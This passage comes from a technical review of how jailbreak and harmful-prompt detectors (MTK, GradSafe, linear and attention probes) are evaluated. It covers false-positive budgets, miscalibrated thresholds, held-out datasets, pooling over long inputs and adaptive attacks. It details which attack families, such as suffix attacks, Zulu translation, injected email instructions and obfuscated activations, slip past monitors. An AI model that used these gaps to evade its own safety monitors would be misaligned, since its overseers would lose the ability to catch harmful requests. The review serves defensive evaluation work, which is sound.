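The last column is the detector's precision. If a share π of requests are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, precision is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is an attack by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies them by 80, to about 1 to 125. Catching every attack would raise the multiplier only to 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to 1,600. However, the table overstates the benefit of lower false-positive rates, because a developer can reach them only by raising the threshold,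 which usually lowers the detection rate too.

Security researchers have worried about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that look for intruders on computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning systems for that task still had false-positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

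A detector used only as a first filter can operate at a higher false-positive rate. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude's live traffic, the first-stage probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, so the relevant part of its ROC curve extends to a false-positive rate of about 5%. For a detector that refuses prompts on its own, the relevant part ends far below 1%.

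The case against relying on AUROC also applies outside jailbreak detection. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for methods that guess whether an example was in a model's training data. They pointed out that false-positive rates above 50%, which are useless in practice, account for more than half of the AUROC. One simple method they examined guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test, but identified no training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two methods for the same task both had an AUROC of about 0.81 on a set of images, but one detected far more training examples at very low false-positive rates.

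Researchers disagree somewhat about which metrics should replace AUROC. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall (another name for the detection rate) for rare events, but warns that both can mislead if the test contains too many of those events. Carlini and colleagues prefer the detection and false-positive rates because neither depends on how common the events are.

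Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and reported that it caught 95% of the attacks in one family at a false-positive rate of 5%. In that test, about 95% of its flags would be correct. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, the same two rates would mean that about 0.2% of its flags were correct. A paper can therefore report the two rates, and each developer can calculate precision, the share of flags that are correct, from the proportion of attacks they expect on their own service.

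### From a permitted rate to a threshold

Developers rarely choose a threshold directly. They choose a permitted false-positive rate α, often called the false-positive budget, and calculate the threshold τ from a calibration set C of harmless prompts:

τ = Q_(1−α)({s(x) : x in C}).

Here s(x) is the score of prompt x, and Q_(1−α) is the (1 − α) quantile, the value that a share α of the scores exceed. A strict budget requires a large calibration set. At 0.05%, the set must contain at least 2,000 prompts before even one can score above the threshold.

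The false-positive budget describes only the calibration set. We can expect the realised false-positive rate, the share of new harmless prompts that the detector flags, to match the budget only if those prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems of text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. The thresholds were higher than the budget required, which spared users some refusals but probably let through some attacks that a lower threshold would have caught.

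### When the calibration prompts are too tidy

A mismatch in the other direction can multiply false alarms, as Tehabsim and colleagues found in the most detailed published test of this problem. They compared four detectors that use internal signals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) with windowed perplexity, the text-only baseline. They ran all five on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the twelve attack families released with MTK. The test used only attack prompts that others had already published, with no adaptive attackers.

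The group first set each detector's threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts, but it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, on 500 harmless prompts that real users wrote, taken from ToxicChat. The group then set new thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results for Llama-2. The attack columns give each detector's average over the twelve families.

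| Detector | ToxicChat false positives, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Much of the apparent detection in the middle column came from thresholds set too low for real users' prompts. With the Dolly threshold, MTK appears to catch nearly every attack, but it would interrupt almost a quarter of harmless requests. With a threshold that keeps false alarms close to the intended 5%, it misses 43% of attacks on average.

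The choice of threshold also matters for the attack family behind MTK's published 95% detection rate. On Llama-2, Tehabsim's group caught 39 of the family's 42 available prompts (93%) with the Dolly threshold, roughly confirming the original claim, but only 18 (43%) with the ToxicChat threshold. Zhang's group also used ToxicChat in their main experiments, but their released code doesn't include the procedure for setting thresholds on it, so nobody can check from the code whether those thresholds had the same problem.

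Chance in drawing the 200 calibration prompts could produce a false-positive rate of about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that, so chance does not explain the excess false alarms. MTK had a lower false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts when its threshold was set on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when it was set on Dolly.

MTK and the linear probe exceeded the budget partly because they had learned from other Dolly prompts, so they gave Dolly prompts low scores, which led to a low threshold. But GradSafe and perplexity use no Dolly prompts and also exceeded the budget on all four models. Another cause may be that curated instructions are more uniform than the prompts people type into a chatbot.

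The same thing happened on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% budget with thresholds set on Dolly. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though imperfectly in both directions. A public log is therefore a better starting point for setting thresholds than curated instructions.

### High AUROC, low detection

With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK's detection rate varied widely between families that it ranked almost equally well. These are some of the results for Llama-2 at the 5% budget.

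| Attack family | AUROC | Caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild | 0.981 | 96% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 0.969 | 94% |
| Prompts refined by another model in a tree search | 0.944 | 80% |
| Added suffix, one repeated request | 0.942 | 11% |
| Request split into parts | 0.922 | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3% |

The tree-search and suffix families differ by 0.002 in AUROC but by 69 percentage points in detection rate. If attack and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 72% at this budget. MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks because most of their scores fell just below the threshold.

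The ROC curve shows the bunching. As the realised false-positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, MTK's detection rate on the suffix family rises from 11.4% to 100%. In a test with 500 harmless prompts, those false-positive rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, so only eleven false alarms separate the two detection rates. A measured false-positive rate of 5.4% has a 95% interval from about 3.7% to 7.7%, which includes both false-positive rates. The result on Llama-3 is more stable, because the AUROC is 0.918 but the detection rate is only 0.2%, and small changes in the threshold would not raise it much.

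Tehabsim and colleagues looked for families of at least 50 prompts that a detector ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.85 or more, but mostly missed, with a detection rate below 20%. They found at least one such family in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. Without the suffix family, the count fell to nine, and the Zulu family accounted for eight of those.

At a 1% budget, the best internal detector was the linear probe on Llama-3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average and had a mean AUROC of 0.938. MTK on the same model had a mean AUROC of 0.962, the highest of any combination in the study, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would pick MTK, even though it caught less than half as many attacks.

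These figures are not a fair ranking of the methods. The group had to adapt HiddenDetect, and had to adapt GradSafe for three of the four models, so versions tuned by the original developers might do better. The figures also measure how many attack prompts the detectors caught, not how many harmful answers they prevented.

A low detection rate can also come from poor ranking. HiddenDetect's AUROC for the suffix family on Llama-3 was 0.09, so harmless prompts usually scored higher than the attacks. Lowering the threshold would flag most harmless prompts before it caught many attacks, so that detector needs a different score. MTK misses attacks from the same family on Llama-2 because of its threshold. A developer who can tolerate more false alarms, for example by sending flagged prompts to a second classifier, could fix this by lowering the threshold.

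AUROC also depends on the prompts used to calculate it. Hu and colleagues measured GradSafe's AUROC on XSTest's safe and unsafe questions and got between 0.94 and 0.98 on three models. Yet even with a loose 10% limit on false refusals on XSTest, GradSafe caught only 0%, 1.7% and 12% of one family of jailbreaks on those models. XSTest's unsafe questions are plain requests, so the AUROC did not measure how well GradSafe separates those jailbreaks from safe prompts.

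### What the perplexity baseline adds

Windowed perplexity has a mean AUROC of 0.574 over the twelve attack families on Llama-2, not far above random guessing, while the internal detectors score between 0.893 and 0.950. Yet at the 1% budget it beat MTK and HiddenDetect on average. Although it helps little with most families, it separates a few almost completely, including the suffix attacks that the internal detectors missed.

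Flagging a prompt when either kind of detector flags it can catch more attacks, but it also produces more false positives. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a detector that combines three signals this way. With each threshold set to flag 5% of 450 harmless prompts, the combined detector flagged about 14% of them, almost exactly the 14.3% expected if the signals were independent (1 − 0.95³).

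Dividing the budget among the signals solves this. If each of k signals gets a budget of α/k, the combination flags at most a share α of the calibration prompts, even if no two signals flag the same prompt. With three signals and a 5% total, each gets about 1.7%. A developer who adds perplexity to a probe therefore catches some additional suffix attacks but must use a stricter threshold for the probe, and with score distributions like MTK's, a slightly stricter threshold can make the probe miss many more attacks. The developer could instead weight the scores and set one threshold on the combined score, as long as they calibrate that score.

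### Changing the reference prompts

The prompts in MTK's reference bank affect the detector's scores, while calibration prompts affect only the threshold. A different random selection for the bank could therefore change the scores of both attacks and harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds. Average AUROC changed little, but on Mistral the detection rate for the suffix family ranged from 0% to 100%. The seed determines the bank, the test prompts and the isolation forest, so they then redrew only the bank and kept the other two fixed, and the detection rate still ranged from 0% to 100%. However, the variation from sampling test prompts was often as large as the variation between banks, so these runs do not show that the bank is always the main source of variation.

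The seeds in the released code gave unusually good results. By average AUROC, they ranked second of the 50 runs on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. The group draws no conclusion about how the original developers chose the seeds. A developer who builds the same detector with a new random bank should expect a somewhat lower AUROC.

To test whether the bank's contents cause the changes, the group replaced 200 of its 800 harmful prompts. One version used replacements that had the same form as the suffix attacks but did not appear in the test, and a control version used ordinary harmful prompts from the original source. The group used three banks for each version, and refitted the detector and recalculated the threshold for each bank. The table shows the average detection rates on Llama-3 at the 5% budget.

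| Harmful prompts put into the bank | Suffix family | Mean of the other eleven families |
|---|---:|---:|
| No replacement | 0.2% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.2% | 78.9% |
| Prompts shaped like the suffix attacks | 100% | 72.7% |

In the control, replacing prompts with ones unlike the suffix family did not improve detection of that family, which is convincing evidence that the resemblance caused the gain. Detection of the other eleven families fell by about six percentage points on average. The mean over all twelve rose from 72% to 75%, so reporting only the mean would hide that loss.

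Vicuna showed the same pattern, but on Mistral the change reduced detection of the suffix family from 43.8% to 32.4%. Mean detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, compared with 41.7% in the control. A developer who adds examples of a missed family to the bank therefore has to test all the other families again.

MTK's score depends on how many harmful reference prompts rank ahead of the nearest harmless ones, which helps explain this sensitivity. On three of the four models, fewer harmful prompts ranked ahead for the suffix attacks than for ordinary harmless prompts, so the attacks scored as more harmless. Adding prompts similar to the attacks to the harmful half of the bank gives the attacks some close harmful neighbours, which probably explains the sudden rise in detection.

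Part of MTK's good ranking of the suffix attacks came from faulty data. The harmful half of the Llama-2 bank contained three formatting errors from the original dataset, and these often ranked near the suffix attacks. Across 50 banks, those with more of the errors tended to have a higher AUROC for suffix attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. The evidence for this comes only from Llama-2, and the errors had little to do with the low detection rate at 5%.

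### What to report

AUROC still belongs in a test report. It needs no threshold, so researchers can compare two detectors before deciding how many false alarms a service can tolerate. It also uses every score, which makes it steadier than a detection rate that depends on a few harmless prompts near the threshold. When the detection rate for an attack family is low, the family's AUROC helps show whether a different threshold could improve results. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend keeping AUROC as a supplement to detection rates measured at low false-positive rates.

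Researchers can also calculate the area only up to the highest tolerable false-positive rate, as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends. *LeakBoost* (2026), which is about detecting training data, uses this partial area alongside detection at fixed low false-positive rates and treats the full AUROC as supplementary. A partial area is less sensitive to the exact threshold, but it still averages over false-positive rates that may be too high for a particular developer.

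Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Readers can then find the detection rate at the false-positive rate they can accept and see whether it changes abruptly nearby. The harmless prompts used to compute the curve should come from traffic like the service's own. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed 10% threshold on XSTest does not replace testing many thresholds on such traffic.

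A deployment decision should rest mainly on the false-positive rate measured on harmless traffic not used for calibration, and on the detection rate for each attack family at the same threshold. The report should also state the target false-positive rate, the source and number of calibration prompts, and the number of prompts in each family. If the detector uses reference prompts, the report should include the range of results across several randomly drawn sets of them. With a 5% target, MTK on Llama-2 has a false-positive rate of 5.4% on 500 ToxicChat prompts, or about 54,000 false alarms per million similar harmless requests.

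## Do detectors recognise attacks unlike their training data?

Activation-based detectors often recognise nearly all new harmful prompts from the datasets used to train them, but far fewer from other datasets. The most common test does not measure this weakness. Researchers combine one dataset of harmful prompts with another of harmless ones, train the detector on a random 80% and test it on the other 20%. The test prompts therefore come from the same two sources as the training prompts and have similar phrasing, length and formatting.

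If every harmful prompt in the data is an instruction and every harmless one is a question, a detector that flags all instructions will score 100% on the random 20% held out for testing, without responding to harm at all. The same detector will get every prompt wrong on a set where the harmful prompts are questions and the harmless ones are instructions. Adding more prompts from the original two sources would not reveal the problem.

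Holding out whole datasets is a stricter test. Researchers train a detector on all but one dataset, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this with each dataset held out in turn. Memorising the style of the training datasets then helps the detector only if the held-out dataset shares that style.

### What probes learn from two datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each source. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was above 98% for every model. The group then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table shows the share of prompts that the probes on Llama-3.1-8B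 classified correctly.

| Harmful training prompts | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points across all the models, though some falls on Dolly were as small as 4 points. On the two harmful datasets, the falls ranged from 56 to 99 points. One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, detected none of the HarmBench requests. The probes mostly erred by classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would make this mistake.

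In the first of several experiments on what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and has no access to the model's activations. On new prompts from its training sources, it was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary alone can therefore separate most of these datasets, so a probe's high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it detects anything deeper. This comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words.

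To test the probes more directly, the next experiment used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then reworded some of the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of those as harmless. For AdvBench on Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 21% to 96%. Since only the phrasing changed, it must have caused most of the false alarms.

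This is the paper's best evidence that the probes respond to surface patterns. The cleaned prompts are somewhat artificial, because GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that resembled the original words, and some of the resulting sentences are odd. But individual words also set off the probes in ordinary English. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

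Wang's group tried activations from the first, middle and last layers, two other kinds of classifier, and versions of the models without instruction tuning, and all of them failed in much the same way. When the group asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost all of those in Alpaca and Dolly. The probes had not learned to extract a distinction that the models could evidently make.

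### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless source has little chance to learn which differences matter. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used much broader training data, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). Fomin merged two similar datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

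The linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. On three other models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Part of the fall may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which need not score prompts on the same scale. The results for individual datasets avoid this problem. Here are some of them for Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and not calibrated on harmless traffic.

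| Dataset held out | Contents | Share flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool results | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with a passage | 42.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 17.4% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 0.4% |

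When trained without Enron emails, the probe flagged more than one in six of them. Many of the emails still in its training data contained attacks, so it may have learned to associate emails in general with attacks. A probe trained on some Enron emails flagged only 0.8% of the other Enron emails it was tested on.

Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test, because a similar dataset may remain in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the training data still included HarmBench, which contains some similar requests. Holding out both together cut the combined detection rate on the two datasets from 71% to 45%. About a tenth of the harmless material also had exact copies in other datasets. Those copies stay in the training data when only one dataset is removed, so some of the results on harmless prompts may be slightly too good.

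Fomin also trained a classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. This is a serious problem for the 11 of 17 datasets that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, because a detector can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. It can't be the only problem, though, because detection accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a real mixture of both when Fomin held them out.

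To remedy this, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified datasets, then trained the probe. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Detection of LLMail improved by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent fell by 34. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry information about harm, so deleting them removes some of that information too. Fomin tried six other remedies, including reweighting the examples, and none improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

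Results also varied between models. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, whereas the one on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 caught none. The probe on the last layer of Llama-3.3-70B caught 65%, so a larger model did not always help. Detection also depended on which token's activations the probe read. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading them at the end of the formatted prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised detection of HarmBench from 43% to 65% but cut detection of LLMail from 71% to 29%. Choosing the position using only one of these datasets would therefore have made detection much worse on the other.

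### Unseen attack families

Datasets differ in more than their attack methods, so testing on a held-out dataset doesn't isolate the effect of a new method. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. Guessing would be right half the time. When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. When they held out one of the ten most successful methods, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and some probes did worse than guessing.

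Predicting whether an attack will succeed is probably harder than detecting an attempt. All the prompts start from harmful requests, so a probe can't predict success by recognising harm. A detector could also recognise a new attack without predicting whether it would work. Still, Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, which would explain why training on one family of jailbreaks may not help with another.

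Hu and colleagues report better results from a detector trained without examples of the attack families it was tested on. They removed prompts marked as jailbreaks from its training data. At their loose threshold, which flagged 10% of XSTest prompts, the detector caught over 85% of attacks with added suffixes and over 97% of those with automatically evolved templates.

Their explanation concerns which activations the detector reads. They took 40 pairs of similar prompts, such as a request to make a bomb and one to make a cake, and copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model's processing of the harmless one. If the model then refused the harmless request, the copied activations must have carried a signal for refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word, and weaker at the last token. In these models, later text can't change the activations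 for earlier tokens, so a signal near the harmful word can survive even if an added suffix weakens it at the end.

A detector that reads only the last token or averages over all tokens may miss this signal. The suffix attacks leave the original request intact, so detecting them is weaker evidence that a detector will recognise attacks that reword the request.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

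The models in Wang's study recognised harmful prompts well when asked directly, which suggests that asking a model to classify its input might also improve a probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to each prompt that told the model to begin its response by classifying the input. A linear probe then read the activations at the end of this instruction. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tried adding a similar question in the Anthropic comparison, but David and Fomin tried to find out which part of the added text was useful.

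The study used 13 benchmarks and three models, and held out whole datasets. Nine of the benchmarks contain harmful prompts, which were ranked against one shared set of harmless prompts. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
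| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped by about 3 to 4 points on Llama and Gemma. Labels with no meaning worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain didn't depend on naming harm. Qwen's probe was already close to the maximum and gained little. Across the three models, the malicious-or-benign instruction improved results in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, and it tended to help most where the original probe was weakest. For example, it raised the AUROC for HarmBench on Llama from 0.81 to 0.91.

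Some other wordings caused large losses that don't show up in the averages. The instruction to read carefully improved results on HarmBench but lowered the AUROC for Mosscap on Llama from 0.83 to 0.63. Any added text moves the point where the probe reads the activations, and that change alone can improve or worsen results. David and Fomin therefore recommend comparing a classification instruction with both neutral added text and no added text. The classification instruction did better than neutral text in 38 of 52 comparisons.

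The method needs little extra computation. A service can process the 29 or so added tokens using the model's stored results for the prompt, read the probe, and discard the added tokens before writing the answer, so the answer doesn't change. The added instruction also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens. Naming the real classes improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate, but David and Fomin describe that estimate as noisy. They do not claim that the probe detects harm itself.

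### Google's tests on unfamiliar prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their January 2026 study around differences between training data and real use. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary prompts in the training set also came from a different product than those in the other two sets. The ordinary prompts used for validation were all unrelated to coding, while those used for testing were all about coding.

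The group trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several messages. For validation, they used only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. The test set added four kinds of prompt that the other sets lacked:

- harmless coding requests padded with whole code repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens
- attacks placed in similarly long inputs
- short attacks altered with publicly known jailbreaks
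- attacks rewritten by an automated red-teamer, a language model that disguises harmful requests

The group excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests that also appeared in the short training data.

The group chose each threshold on the validation set, weighting ordinary false positives at 50, missed attacks at 5 and borderline false positives at 2, as already described. A threshold that flags one more ordinary prompt in 100 is therefore worth choosing only if it also catches more than ten extra attacks per 100 of one kind, or an equivalent number across several kinds.

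The table shows error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and classified it. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token when averaging the tokens' scores.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red-teaming missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
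| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

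The mean linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and 70% of known jailbreaks. The probe that the group selected for further work missed 3% of the long attacks and 2.4% of the jailbreaks, and flagged slightly fewer ordinary prompts. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages. The group chose this probe after seeing the test results, so these figures may make it look slightly better than it is. It was chosen partly because another design with a lower error had much wider margins of uncertainty.

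The selected probe still missed 42% of the 431 prompts from the automated red-teamer (95% interval about 38% to 47%). A prompt counted as an attack only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version without safety training gave to the original request, which excluded requests that had become harmless in the rewriting. The red-teamer rewrote each request once and got no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks from human red-teamers who can keep trying.

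These error rates also depend heavily on the weights. An earlier version of the study used a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks. With that weight, a probe of the selected type flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, but it missed 70% of the automated red-teamer's prompts and 10% of long attacks.

### Why long inputs defeat averages and maxima

Averaging fails on long inputs because harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose k of a prompt's n tokens belong to a harmful passage and score h, while the rest score b. Their mean is

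b + (k/n)(h − b).

Suppose a probe's scores, taken before the sigmoid function so that they can be negative, are 6 for each of 50 harmful tokens and −2 for every other token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean score is 2, which is above a threshold of 0. The mean falls to −1.6 in 1,000 tokens and to −1.9996 in 900,000, almost the same as the −2 it would be without the harmful passage. Averaging can therefore make the probe miss an attack even when it scores every harmful token correctly.

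Learned weights help less as prompts get longer. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they receive about 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 1% in a 900,000-token one. This dilution would explain why the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks despite catching nearly all the known jailbreaks, which are much shorter.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, because extra harmless tokens can't lower the highest score. But each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability q, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of n tokens gets flagged with probability

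1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each token in a harmless input had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering the detector, the false-positive rate would be about 0.01% for 100 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the false-positive rate still rises with length. In Google's test, replacing the attention probe's weighted average with a maximum reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to zero, but raised the false-positive rate on long harmless inputs from zero to 44%. Google had set the thresholds using a validation set with no long harmless inputs, so the procedure did not guard against these false positives.

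The selected probe averages over short stretches and then takes the maximum. For a window of ten tokens ending at token t, each head of the probe calculates

v̄_t = Σ α_j·v_j / Σ α_j,

where v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its learned weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens. The head's score is the highest v̄_t in the prompt. A harmful passage can fill a window however long the rest of the document is, while one stray high score usually has to compete with nine others. If the ten tokens had equal weights and independent random errors, averaging would reduce the typical error to about a third of its size for one token.

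Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked. The probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe came close to that miss rate after training only on shorter prompts.

Tests on data that matched the training data would not have shown the need for either change. On a set of public classification tasks of this kind, the plain attention probe was among the best designs, so a developer relying on those results could have chosen a probe that missed most attacks in long documents.

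### Surface patterns, or the wrong data and pooling?

Wang's group think these results show that probes mainly detect surface patterns and give a false sense of security. Kramár's group also found that probes were fragile on unfamiliar prompts, but got much better results by changing the training data and how the probe combines token scores.

For long inputs, the evidence favours the second reading. The two linear probes in Google's table had the same kind of training but combined the token scores differently. The probe that took the mean missed 99% of long attacks, while the other missed 1.7%, so the activations must have contained evidence of the attacks that the mean diluted. Replacing the mean also reduced the share of known jailbreaks missed from 70% to 3%.

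However, the moving-average probe also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 8% for the mean. It may have responded to the subject as much as to harmful intent, which is closer to what Wang's group found. Better pooling can strengthen a weak signal, but it can't separate a security lesson from an attack if the token scores don't already distinguish them.

Broader training data also helps. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang's narrowly trained probes detected 15% and 42% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe detected 91% without being trained on that dataset. The difference is smaller on HarmBench, where Wang's probes detected 7.5% and 29%, and Fomin's detected 43%. The two studies used different classifiers, and Fomin's AdvBench result probably benefited from training on HarmBench. A lack of variety in the training data therefore seems to explain part of the failure Wang's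 group found, but Fomin's probe still missed more than half of HarmBench after training on 16 other datasets.

It is less clear that the remaining gap comes from relying on a few identifiable patterns. Fomin converted the activations into more interpretable features and examined the 50 with the largest weights. For 14 of them, the weight fell by at least half or changed sign when one particular dataset was left out of training, which suggests that the feature depended on that dataset. But removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the poor results on new datasets.

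Text-based detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar prompts. Fomin tested the probe on held-out datasets and compared it with LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, at thresholds where each flagged 3% to 4% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 60% of jailbreaks, compared with LlamaGuard's 29%, but 65% of plain harmful requests, compared with LlamaGuard's 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed one in five of the automated red-teamer's prompts, half as many as Google's selected probe. Poor results on new attacks alone therefore don't show that reading activations is the wrong approach.

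Wang's cleaned and reworded prompts are still the most direct test of whether a probe responds to phrasing or to harm. Running that test on probes trained with many datasets and better pooling would show whether these changes make probes rely less on phrasing or only make that reliance harder to notice.

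## What do red-teaming and live traffic add?

Red-teaming shows how well a detector holds up when people attack the guarded system, see what it blocks and change their approach. Live traffic shows how often the detector flags the requests that a service receives. A fixed attack suite can't show either, because its attacks existed before the test began, and often before the detector did.

A fixed suite of attacks measures protection only against attackers who don't respond to the defence. Suppose a detector blocks 95 of the 100 attack methods in a suite, and the other five always work. The measured attack success rate is 5%. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will eventually find one of the five and use it for every later request, so their success rate will approach 100%. If the developer then blocks those five too, the measured rate falls to zero, but the attacker can still invent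 another method.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. In most of the original tests, the success rate had been near zero. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports that adaptive attackers could also defeat probes that monitor a model's activations, though some designs resisted better than others and evasion made the model worse at a complex task.

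Fixed suites are still useful for quickly comparing two versions of a detector. A detector that misses many known attacks has a weakness, whatever red-teamers find later. A good result on a fixed suite is much weaker evidence that the detector works well.

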